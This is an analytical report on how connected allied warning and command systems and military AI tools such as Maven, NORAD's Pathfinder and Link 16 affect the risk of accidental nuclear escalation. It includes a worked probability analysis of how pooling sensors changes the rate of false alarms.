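# How interoperable allied AI systems affect the risk of accidental nuclear escalation

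## Basic concepts: accidental escalation, warning systems and alliances

Allied states increasingly connect the systems they use to detect attacks and direct their forces. One country's radars and satellites send data to another's command centres, and artificial intelligence (AI) now sorts much of it. Some of these alliances include nuclear-armed states, so the connected systems help shape what leaders believe when they might consider using nuclear weapons. Analysts disagree about whether these connections make accidental escalation to nuclear use more or less likely.

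Suppose a radar on an ally's territory picks up several fast objects during a tense week. A classifier, a program that labels sensor data, marks them as ballistic missiles. The label appears on a shared display in several capitals, and if it is correct, the first impact is minutes away.

Sharing warning data can help allies catch a false alarm. Another ally's satellite, which looks for the heat of rocket engines, may have seen no launch, and somebody can point that out before anyone acts. An officer who knows the region may recognise a test that a neighbour announced the week before. A radar close to the launch site can also give a distant capital more time than it would have had alone. But sharing can also make a false alarm more dangerous. Five governments may treat their agreement as confirmation when all five are relying on the same program's guess. If one of them sends up aircraft as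 a precaution, the opponent may see them and start preparing, and those preparations may then appear on the shared screen as further evidence of an attack.

### Three kinds of escalation

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, defines nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict growing past a threshold that at least one party considers critical and ending in the use of nuclear weapons. A state can escalate deliberately, by misjudging its opponent, or by accident.

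In deliberate escalation, the simplest kind, a state intentionally crosses a threshold. Germany, for example, began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War because it hoped to cripple the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee how the act will affect its opponent. The RAND Corporation monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) gives the Korean War as a leading example. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove into North Korea, and American leaders dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that they had not understood. It entered the war, and two more years of fighting followed. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked China. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the real threshold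 was the 38th parallel, much further south.

Accidental escalation starts with a mistaken or unauthorised action. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. After the initial mistake, both sides escalated deliberately.

This report covers inadvertent and accidental escalation, and considers deliberate escalation mainly where they trigger it. Retaliation after a false report of attack is hard to classify, because the government chose to strike back but the attack never happened. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin defended themselves for hours against attacks that historians now recognise did not happen. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response, and three days later Congress authorised the president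 to use force in defence of South Vietnam. This report counts a response to a false alarm as accidental escalation because the problem to fix is the false alarm.

The main reason to distinguish these kinds of escalation is that they need different remedies. A threat may deter a government that is weighing whether to escalate, but a government that doesn't realize it faces that choice needs information about where its opponent's thresholds lie. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, sound procedures and well-trained operators. Measures that deter a deliberate attack may also raise the chance of an accident.

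### From detection to orders

Five steps separate the ignition of a rocket motor from an order to a missile crew: detection, assessment, consultation, decision and transmission. The American version is the easiest to describe. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* gives an official outline, and *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) goes through a 111-page warning manual that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) issued in 2011 and later released in redacted form. Newer procedures may have replaced some of the details.

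To detect a launch, a warning system must distinguish it from aurora, solar glare and known satellites. According to the manual, operators can adjust the balance between a system's ability to do its job and its rate of anomalous reports, but they cannot eliminate the potential for such reports. The balance they choose depends on the warning's purpose. For theatre warning, which protects forces in a region against shorter-range missiles, they put speed first and accept more false reports, because soldiers lose little by taking shelter unnecessarily. Strategic warning, which informs decisions about nuclear weapons, is supposed to be unambiguous. Hayes points out that the same infrared satellites supply data for both kinds of warning.

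During assessment, analysts combine sensor reports with intelligence to judge whether an attack is under way. US analysts look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar, because something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same time. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, then judges whether North America is under attack, so even the best-known national warning system involves an ally.

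The assessment goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference. Advisers may make recommendations, but only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, France and Russia also leave the decision to one leader, while China may require approval from a collective body. Russia and the United States can launch some forces within minutes on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A false alarm is most dangerous where a leader may feel compelled to respond before anyone can show that it is false.

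Transmission carries an authenticated order to silos, bombers and submarines. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes very-low-frequency transmitters whose signals penetrate seawater, and aircraft that can relay orders if an attack destroys the ground stations.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications. The US Department of Defense gives it five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. Some estimates put the American total at more than 200 separate systems, and most of them also serve conventional operations. Specialists call this overlap entanglement.

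Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes the authority to direct nuclear forces from the means of exercising it. This distinction is useful for alliances because an ally can be deeply involved in the means, supplying radar tracks and hosting relay stations, without sharing any of the authority.

### Extended deterrence

Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Russia and Belarus have such an arrangement. NATO has the most elaborate one, and three of its members, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, have nuclear weapons. The United States keeps absolute control and custody of the nuclear weapons it stations in Europe. Several allies contribute aircraft that can carry those weapons in a conflict, and others provide conventional support for nuclear operations.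 Every member except France sits in the Nuclear Planning Group, which has been the alliance's senior forum for nuclear matters since 1966.

Non-nuclear allies matter to nuclear decisions they do not take, partly because they supply some of the evidence for them. One of the large American early-warning radars stands in Greenland, a Danish territory, and the 2011 manual lists American ground stations in Germany, Japan and South Korea that process satellite warning data. A crisis may also well begin with an ally, since an attack on one, or a false report of an attack, invokes the promise of nuclear protection. An opponent who sees a non-nuclear ally loading its nuclear-capable aircraft cannot easily tell whether the ally is taking a precaution or preparing to attack.

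NATO (2026) called nuclear consultation a fundamental principle of its policy after a February 2026 meeting at which allies practised the procedure. The Pentagon says that the president "may consult" allies, depending on the situation. The two statements are compatible enough in a crisis that lasts for days, but in one that lasts for minutes, the word "may" leaves the president free to act without consulting allies. In June 2026, ministers reaffirmed their commitment to sharing the responsibilities and risks of deterrence (NATO, 2026), so an ally can share the risk of a decision without having had time to comment on it.

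NATO regards its three separate centres of nuclear decision-making as a strength because an adversary must take each into account. They may also guard against error, but only to the extent that London, Paris and Washington base their judgements on different evidence.

### What the AI does, and how closely allies connect it

Military AI covers several kinds of program, and they go wrong in different ways. It helps to sort them by task.

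Early-warning systems have long used rule-based software to classify sensor data. This software gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can check how it reached a result. Newer classifiers learn patterns from examples. They handle complicated signals better, but it is harder to find out why they reached a given answer.

Other programs perform data fusion, combining reports from many sensors into one estimate. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors whose data was previously held in separate systems. Operators reportedly see a fuller picture and assess threats faster, which is a real benefit, but faster assessments are not necessarily more accurate.

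Forecasting is a third task. SIPRI's researchers expect software to be good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which is a matter of physics, but bad at inferring what the government that fired it intends. In a nuclear crisis, leaders often need to know that intent most.

Finally, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise reports and draft options for a commander. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. He worried more about models outside NC3, because a summary written for a conventional purpose can end up in a nuclear assessment, and the leader who reads the assessment may never learn that an AI model contributed to it. In an alliance, that model might belong to another country.

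Experts disagree about whether AI is already being integrated into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into these systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had concluded that such integration was very probably under way. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since some people count as AI the rule-based software that has been used in warning systems for decades. But it is also partly substantive. In its 2025 posture statement, STRATCOM openly discusses adopting machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture, which is hard to reconcile with an absence of intent. STRATCOM also promises in the statement to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use.

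Interoperability, the ability of different states' forces to exchange data and act on it together, comes in degrees. At the lowest, allies agree on common message formats, so that one country's ship can read another's reports. An example is Link 16, the tactical data network of the United States, NATO and their partners. With shared data, allies receive the same sensor reports but draw their own conclusions. For example, American warning information goes continuously to the Canadian government and to a British space operations centre. With a shared operating picture, allies see one fused display, for which software has already grouped the reports and classified what they probably are. At the highest degree, allies use the same model or platform, as with NATO's Maven system, so two headquarters that start from different sensors may still have the same blind spot.

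Each degree of interoperability saves time and labour, but it also means that judgements several national staffs used to make separately are made for everybody by one staff or one program.

### Normal accidents

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the classic account of why this might matter. In some systems the parts interact in ways their designers cannot fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that they react to one another too fast for anyone to step in. Small faults in such a system will sooner or later combine into an unplanned failure, and in that sense the accident is normal. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Limits of safety*. He argued that extra safety devices often bring hidden common-mode failures, in which one fault defeats several devices at once, that tight coupling spreads a failure quickly,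 and that organisations with interests to protect learn poorly from near misses. Hayes fears that American warning systems have become more vulnerable to such failures. In the 1980s experts took some comfort from a loose chain of regional commands that would dampen a local error, but he now sees a centralised global system that could amplify one. His evidence is a manual of procedures, so it bears on how an error could spread but not on how often that happens.

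Not every failure of a complex weapon fits Perrow's theory. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives the example of a Patriot air-defence battery whose computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running for too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not believe that soldiers would leave the computer on for so long. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but the failure came from contractors who did not know how the army used their product. If that is the usual pattern, better development would prevent many accidents that Perrow considered inevitable. An alliance makes such development harder because the users belong to several armies.

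### Three positions

One view is that integration reduces mistakes. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to cut false positives and confirm real threats sooner. They base this on official priorities and on what the technology should be able to do, not on measured performance in a warning centre. Their expectation is still plausible, because more sensors in more places give more chances to catch an error.

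The opposing view is that integration increases mistakes. *Summary of “Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that technical failures in AI could interact with human and strategic pressures in a crisis and lead to miscalculation. Shanahan grants that AI may improve early warning, but thinks the dangers of much faster nuclear decisions and less human involvement outweigh the gains.

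A third position is that all this matters little compared with the physical effects of attacks. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional war in Europe could push Moscow towards nuclear use because NATO would be destroying Soviet air-defence radars and hunting Soviet missile submarines. Soviet leaders would have had good reason to fear losing their ability to retaliate, however much NATO improved its software.

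Sceptics can also cite CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, which observes that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This record is some reassurance about stray shots and rogue officers, but much less about false alarms, because a leader who believes the alarm will authorise the response. American leaders, for example, authorised the air strikes that followed the false alarm in the Gulf of Tonkin.

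## What allies have connected and where AI is used

Allied governments have confirmed using AI mostly in the software their headquarters use for conventional operations. The links that carry missile warnings between countries are older and closer to nuclear decisions, and officials have not described any AI in most of them, though North America is a partial exception. The table shows the position in late 2026. "Unconfirmed" means that officials have not described any AI in a link, though it may still contain some.

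| Link | Data that goes in | What AI does | Who receives the output | Nearness to nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven Smart System | Intelligence reports, imagery, target lists, operations logs | Confirmed: fusion, planning, help with targeting | Staff of Allied Command Operations | Indirect, through the commander's picture of a crisis |
| US Pacific mission network | Partners' operational data and plans | Confirmed: Maven, for planning and target selection | US and partner staffs, including Japan's | Indirect |
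| NATO satellite surveillance (APSS) | National and commercial satellite data | Unconfirmed | NATO intelligence staff and commanders | Indirect |
| Shared early warning to NATO | US infrared detections of launches | Unconfirmed | Ramstein command centre, missile-defence units | Close: the US also relies on infrared satellites for nuclear warning |
| NORAD | Satellite, radar and air-surveillance data | Confirmed for fusing sensor data; unconfirmed for judging a missile attack | US and Canadian governments | Closest: its commander assesses attacks on North America |
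| US–Japan–South Korea exchange | Radar tracks and launch warnings | Unconfirmed in the link; planned for the US–South Korean command system | The three militaries | Close: the missiles belong to a nuclear-armed state |
| JEWEL (not yet built) | Infrared satellite data, later radar | Unconfirmed | France and Germany, later others | Close for France |
| HALO (exploratory) | Data from members' military satellites | Unconfirmed | Eight allies and NATO | Unclear |

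### Command

NATO's main AI platform is the Maven Smart System, a version of software that the American company Palantir also supplies to the US military. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which handles the alliance's information technology, finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined what it wanted. The agency bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which runs all of NATO's military operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the software uses large language models and other machine learning to combine intelligence, support targeting and planning, and speed up decisions.

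Much of what Maven does is bring together records that NATO staffs keep in separate systems for targets, intelligence and the operations centre's log. It uses what its developers call an ontology, an agreed description of what counts as a unit, a place or an event, so that programs can search all the records. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the project, said that NATO added more than 50 applications in 2025, as Rozouvan reported in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The system had more than 10,000 users when SIGNAL Media published *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

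Maven accepts any AI model, and NATO has so far named models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. Two officers could ask it the same question and get summaries from different models, so Maven has no single error rate.

Sources differ on how far the Maven rollout has progressed. SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, announced on 30 June 2026 that Maven had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November after an interview with David, reports only initial operating capability. They could both be right, because SHAPE's milestone seems to describe the software rather than its adoption. According to SHAPE's release, reproduced in the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), NCIA had confirmed that the software met all of the command's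 requirements. The release added that the milestone opened the way to further installation at subordinate headquarters, so the rollout was unfinished. In November everyone in Allied Command Operations could use Maven, but the rest of NATO was still waiting for it, and David complained about mid-ranking officers who preferred to keep using PowerPoint.

Both descriptions fit a product that is finished but not yet fully adopted. That is an inference, though, and the journalist may have used the wrong term. Rozouvan and SIGNAL Media erred in the opposite direction by dropping the word "technical" and reporting full operational capability.

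NATO's security board also cleared Maven for the alliance's classified network. David said that this authorised its use "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". SHAPE's release did not mention nuclear planning, so it is unclear whether "everything" includes it. But NATO's supreme commander has both nuclear and conventional planning duties, and he relies on a single picture of a crisis for both. Maven can influence nuclear advice through that picture even if no nuclear planner uses it. Shanahan was worried about this indirect route into nuclear assessments.

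Public evidence of testing is thin. SHAPE said that NATO had tested Maven extensively over the previous year, but the one result it described came from the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where Maven automated the scripting of events and the responses of the opposing force. This helps the people who run exercises, but it is poor evidence of how the software would handle an ambiguous report in a real crisis. An official told Janes that, for technical reasons, Maven would not undergo official testing alongside other systems at NATO's 2025 interoperability exercise. A NATO officer said in March 2026 that the alliance needed to be careful about how it was "pouring data in and pulling data out", Janes reported.

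Several allies have a more basic objection, which is that the system depends on a single American supplier. SHAPE's announcement deliberately left out Palantir's name, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish account of reporting by The Times. France and Germany have long been sceptical of making key command systems depend on the company, and Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026) reported that France's intelligence service had recently stopped using Palantir. Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands were reportedly more willing, although the same article said the Dutch were still evaluating Maven in July. Poland, by contrast, has signed its own contract for Maven, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

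David answers doubters that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. If so, Palantir cannot secretly read allied intelligence or change the software without NATO's approval. But France and Germany are worried about dependence, and owning the servers does little to reduce it if nobody else can supply the software. Kort.news found no European alternative. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that European allies need to be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States.

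Palantir is also bidding to supply the software for a planned NATO missile-defence system, which would detect, track and analyse ballistic and hypersonic missiles. If it wins, the same company will supply both the platform commanders use to follow a crisis and the software used to warn them of incoming missiles.

Allies in the Pacific are also connecting their systems. US Indo-Pacific Command used to rely mainly on separate two-way networks with each ally, but officers there said 2026 was the first year in which partners shared a single operational picture, according to UA.News' *US Command Reports Common Operational Picture with Partners*, which summarised a Breaking Defense report. Japanese staff used Maven for the first time, including for joint strikes. Australia, Britain and the United States have put common AI algorithms on patrol aircraft that hunt submarines, under their AUKUS pact.

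### Warning

Missile warning is the allied connection closest to nuclear decisions, and the United States supplies most of it. NATO owns no warning satellites. Burke (2012), in *AFSPC supports NATO ballistic missile defense declaration at NATO summit*, described a continuous feed of infrared launch detections from American satellites to Ramstein air base in Germany, as accurate and timely as the one US forces get. About 1,000 American and allied personnel tested the feed in an exercise that April. Burke did not mention AI, and whether any has since been added to the feed is unconfirmed.

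NATO's missile-defence command centre is also at Ramstein. NATO combines the satellite data there with tracks from an American radar at Kürecik in Türkiye, and can direct interceptors at sites in Romania and Poland and on ships. After an Iranian missile threatened allied territory in March 2026, NATO personnel identified it, confirmed its trajectory, alerted the defences and launched an interceptor in under ten minutes, a SHAPE spokesman said in Joint Forces News' *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture*. If that defensive launch had been a mistake, it would have wasted an interceptor, but the same sort of data can also reach people who are considering retaliation.

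Canadians and Americans work in a single command at NORAD, which goes further than sharing data. Its American commander has a Canadian deputy and answers to both governments. NORAD warns of attack by air, missile or sea and controls North American airspace. The commander also heads US Northern Command, a US-only headquarters that would direct the interceptors against incoming ballistic missiles. Canada declined to join that missile defence in 2005. Canadians can therefore help judge whether an attack is real, but only Washington decides how to respond to a nuclear attack.

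NORAD is also the only warning organisation in this inventory with a confirmed data-fusion tool, Pathfinder. Officials have described it mainly as an aid to air surveillance, which covers bombers and cruise missiles. They have not said that NORAD uses it to determine whether a ballistic missile attack is under way. That offers only limited reassurance, because bombers and cruise missiles can also carry nuclear weapons.

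Several radars that contribute to American missile warning are on allied territory. Besides the one in Greenland, British crews operate a large radar at Fylingdales in northern England that serves both governments, and the United States has missile-tracking radars in Japan. Britain receives data from Fylingdales and has nuclear weapons of its own, while Greenland gets little in return for hosting its radar.

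In Asia, South Korea and Japan used to exchange warnings of North Korean launches through the United States. Each had a separate information system with the United States, and in June 2023 the three countries' defence ministers agreed to connect the two systems, according to TRT World's *US, South Korea, Japan to share North Korean missile warning data* (2023). The combined link became fully operational that December. It carries data in real time, and the allies also share radars so that each can cover the others' blind spots. They tested the arrangement again in September 2026, according to Kim in *Japan-South Korea Technology Cooperation Reinforces Trilateral Missile-Tracking Network With U.S*.

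The confirmed plan for AI is in the command network that South Korea shares with the United States. An analyst told Kim that South Korea is upgrading this network so that software can search satellite images for signs that mobile launchers are preparing to fire. The opening summary of Kim's article says the three-way warning network is gaining AI-enabled image analysis and automated decision support, but the details later in the article concern the two-way command network, so the three-way network may have no AI. The command network is arguably the more sensitive place for AI, because Washington and Seoul also plan together for South Korean conventional forces to support American nuclear operations.

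### European projects

European governments want their own warning satellites. France and Germany signed a letter of intent for JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout) on 15 October 2025. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *JEWEL* acknowledges that Europe still depends on American early warning. Under the plan, each country would put one or two infrared satellites into geostationary orbit to watch continuously for missile launches. A common interface would let the two national systems exchange data in real time. Once the satellites detected a missile, ground radars would take over tracking it.

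The ministry expects a first capability by the early 2030s. Germany may be ready slightly sooner. Its negotiations for two satellites were nearly complete in November 2026, with papers due before parliament in December and first capabilities possible in 2029 or 2030, according to UA.News' *Germany plans to purchase satellites to detect ballistic missile launches*. The ministry's description includes real-time data processing but no AI. One stated purpose is to identify who carried out an attack. This may be the system's most important nuclear use for France, which does not launch on warning, because a president who intends to retaliate after an attack has to know who launched it. The satellites would also give Europe a second set of sensors for checking an American report.

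HALO, short for Hybrid Alliance Layered Operations in Space, is at an earlier stage. Eight allies launched the project on 7 July 2026 to connect their military satellites into one large network for communications, intelligence and missile tracking. The satellites would remain under national ownership and control. In the speech announcing HALO, NATO called it a project "to explore" a constellation, although headlines made it sound like an actual one. Al Majalla's *A HALO for NATO* reports that the alliance has not disclosed details including the number of satellites, the communications protocols, the encryption, the budget and the timetable. The data formats are also still unknown, so nobody can say what AI would do in the system.

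HALO's eight members are Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Türkiye, so none of NATO's three nuclear powers belongs. HALO could some day let non-nuclear allies see a missile launch without relying on Washington. Nothing public suggests that anyone has arranged for that information to reach an American, British or French leader in time.

Allies already share other satellite data. Through the surveillance programme APSS, 19 allies, including the United States and France, have pooled national and commercial satellites, as NATO (2026) explains. The programme has supplied data to Allied Command Operations since reaching an initial operational capability in December 2025, according to NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability*. At sea, NATO has run a maritime picture called MAINSAIL around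 the clock since December 2024, and NATO Allied Command Transformation has since added data from a project to detect early signs of trouble. These systems give officers context for judging whether an attack warning from another system is plausible.

### What the standards cover

All of this depends on technical standards, and those standards are much better at moving data than at conveying how far to trust it.

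A tactical data link is a radio network that carries a fixed set of message types. On Link 16, units take turns transmitting in time slots of about eight thousandths of a second, so many can share a frequency. A typical message contains a track number, a position, a speed and an identity such as "friend" or "hostile". In the August 2026 exercise Pacific Dragon, ships and aircraft from seven countries used such links so that one unit could detect a missile and others could track it or respond (Eurasia Review, *Pacific Dragon Strengthens Multinational Missile Defense Across Indo-Pacific*).

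Link 16 messages also include a track-quality number, which measures how precisely the sender knows the object's position. It doesn't measure whether the object has been identified correctly, so a missile can have an excellent number and still be misidentified. When several units see the same object, the one with the best number normally reports it and the others don't. This prevents one aircraft from appearing on the screen as four, but a distant headquarters may see a single track whether one radar or four observed the object.

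NATO members agree on such formats in standardisation agreements, or STANAGs, which each country then has to implement in its own equipment. Maven complies with STANAG 4774, which sets the format of confidentiality labels, and STANAG 4778, which sets out how to bind a label to a piece of data so that it stays attached as the data moves. With labels, software can enforce conditions that officers would otherwise have to remember. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's AI chief, told SIGNAL Media that if a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, his team can tag the file so that it never appears in the targeting software.

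Countries will not hand over their networks to one another. In Federated Mission Networking, which grew out of the coalition's difficulties in Afghanistan, each country keeps its own network and connects it to the others through agreed interfaces. Lubecke described a decade of "incremental, really hard progress". Maven is partly an attempt to connect allies faster by putting them all on one platform. An advantage of the older approach is that a country can join and still keep its own software for interpreting the data.

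Allies have no common way to describe an AI judgement. The two labelling agreements do not require a country to record which model classified an image, what data trained it or how it performed in tests. Suppose that two allies' classifiers both report a missile with a confidence of 0.9. In past trials, 90 of every 100 objects that the first classifier scored at 0.9 were missiles, compared with 60 of every 100 for the second. An officer who receives only the scores cannot tell that the first warning has a 10% chance of being wrong and the second a 40% chance, and may treat them as equally reliable. Fusion software that treats the scores as equivalent will make the same mistake faster.

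NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. The strategy commits allies to six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Reliability, for instance, requires defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. But the strategy sets no maximum error rate for classifiers whose output allies put on a shared display. The political agreement behind it has also weakened. The International Centre for Defence and Security argues that the second Trump administration has cast aside many of the concerns on which the strategy was based and now puts speed first, while European governments still stress safety and transparency. Since the United States supplies much of the software, other allies are likely to adopt its standards.

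### Nuclear command and what stays separate

American officials say they want AI in the systems that support nuclear decisions but do not want it to make those decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never be allowed to decide. In 2025, the command promised to keep a human "in the loop".

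The American promise to keep a human in the loop is worth having, but it covers less than it seems to. An officer who reads a display and passes on what it shows counts as a human in the loop, even if software produced every label on the screen. The promise also governs only American procedures, so it doesn't cover an ally's classifier that labels a radar track before the track reaches an American command centre.

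As far as is publicly known, launch authority is not connected to any of these networks. NORAD assesses attacks but cannot order a response. Maven can propose targets to NATO staff, but it has no known role in authorising nuclear weapons. A fault in allied software could therefore mislead a leader, but it could not launch a weapon.

Much remains classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the programs that filter American satellite data now use machine learning, whether NATO's nuclear planners work from Maven, or how much weight NORAD gives to reports from allied sensors. The governments concerned have also not said publicly whether a warning passed from one country to another includes any record of the software that helped produce it.

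## How pooling sensors changes the number of false alarms

The argument for connecting allied sensors rests mostly on probability and does not depend on AI. A nuclear missile attack is so unlikely on any given day that a single alarm is probably false, however good the sensor. If a second sensor that works differently also raises the alarm, an attack can become the more likely explanation.

### What an alarm is worth

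Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the chance of an attack once an alarm has sounded. Take the chance that an attack occurs and sets off the alarm, and divide it by the chance of an alarm for any reason. If A stands for an attack, S for an alarm, and the vertical bar means "given", then:

P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) / [P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A)]

P(A) is called the prior. It is how likely an attack was before anybody heard the alarm.

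In this illustrative example, the chance of an attack on a crisis day is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor chain, meaning a sensor plus the people and software that interpret it, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm and detects a real attack 99% of the time.

Over ten million such days, there would be 100 attacks. A single chain would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms on the other days, so an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack. With two independent chains, both would detect the same 98 attacks, but they would raise false alarms on the same day only about 10 times. Alarms from both chains on the same day would therefore mean about a 91% chance of attack. They would still be wrong about one time in eleven, which is a high error rate if the response is nuclear.

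An alarm is 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 divided by 0.001), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 990. The odds fall by a factor of about 100 when a working chain that could have detected the attack reports nothing. If one ally's radar raises the alarm and another's satellite detects no launch, the chance of attack falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. This reduction is probably the most common benefit of a second sensor, since most alarms are false.

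Multiplying the two chains' false-alarm probabilities is valid only if the chains are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. If a single fault can mislead both chains, the second alarm adds less confirmation, and possibly none.

American records from 1977 to 1983, used in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), give some idea of how checking works in practice. When one sensor system gave a sign of a possible attack, NORAD called a Missile Display Conference to investigate. It called 999 of these, between 43 and 255 a year. It called a Threat Assessment Conference only six times, when the evidence looked more serious, normally because a second sensor system backed up the first. No American alarm is known to have reached the third stage, the Missile Attack Conference, which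 brings in the president.

So checking removed more than 99% of the alarms at the first step. But six in seven years is still far more than the example's one joint false alarm in a million days. Real sensors are noisier than those in the example, and officers did not always wait for two of them to agree. In October 1979, a single radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile, and that alone led to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

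### Should one alarm be enough?

Whether pooling reduces false alarms depends on what the allies do with the pooled reports. The table uses the same illustrative numbers and assumes that the chains are independent of one another and that each could have detected the attack.

| Rule for alerting everyone | False alarms per crisis day | Real attacks missed | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
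| One chain alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Two chains, both must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 91% |
| Five chains, any one is enough | 1 in 200 | Almost none | 0.2% |
| Five chains, at least two must agree | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 million | 50% |

If an alert requires both chains to agree, there are almost no false alarms, but the allies miss about 2% of real attacks because either chain can fail to detect one. If an alarm from any one of five allies alerts everyone, there are about five times as many false alarms as with one chain, even if the systems are perfectly connected. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alert rises from 3% with one chain to 14% with five.

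Letting any one alarm alert everyone is reasonable for theatre warning, where the alert tells troops to take cover, but it is a bad rule for strategic warning, where the alert readies nuclear forces. A government whose missile submarines would survive an attack can still retaliate afterwards, so it has time to wait for a second sensor.

Despite its advantages, the two-of-five rule can raise an alarm when an attack is very unlikely. In a real attack, four or five chains would nearly always raise the alarm. If exactly two do and the other three report nothing, the evidence roughly cancels out, and the probability of an attack is still about 1 in 100,000, as it was before any chain reported. An officer whose screen shows the two alarms but not the three silences cannot know this.

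Governments may also relax the rule in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia require signs of attack from both satellites and radars in calm times, but accept either one when tension is high. They cite a similar American practice described by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command. In his account, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. A warning from one type of sensor could therefore be enough if intelligence pointed to high tension.

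In the example, that would make sense only if tension raised the chance of an attack about a thousandfold, to 1 in 100. A single alarm would then mean a 91% chance of attack. But 1 in 100,000 was already the chance on a crisis day, so raising it for tension would count the tension twice. This mistake is easier to make in an alliance, because five governments may all report that the situation is tense when they are describing the same crisis.

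### Where the AI threshold comes in

A classifier normally produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software reports a missile. Lowering the threshold catches more real missiles but also mislabels more harmless objects as missiles. Operators of older systems faced the same trade-off, but changing one setting in a learned classifier can shift the balance for every user at once.

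Small changes in an ally's alarm threshold greatly affect how likely an attack is when both allies' alarms sound. Suppose an ally worried about missing an attack lowers its threshold, so that its chain detects 99.9% of attacks instead of 99% but produces ten times as many false alarms. If both allies do this, the chance of an attack given two alarms falls from 91% to 9%. If only one does, it falls to about 50%. An officer in another capital would see the same two alarms in each case, and could not tell the cases apart without knowing each ally's threshold and error rate.

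Those error rates are hard to measure. No state has suffered an attack with nuclear missiles, so developers have no real examples to train a classifier on. They have to use missile tests, space launches, conventional strikes and simulations. These can be used to train software to recognize a rocket motor, but they are a poor guide to an attack in which the enemy may be jamming radars and hiding its launches.

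Proving that false alarms are rare takes years. To be 95% confident that a chain gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 1,000 days, engineers would need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. To test directly whether two chains give a joint false alarm on only one day in a million, they would need more than 8,000 years. Because that is impossible, any such claim depends on assuming that the chains are independent.

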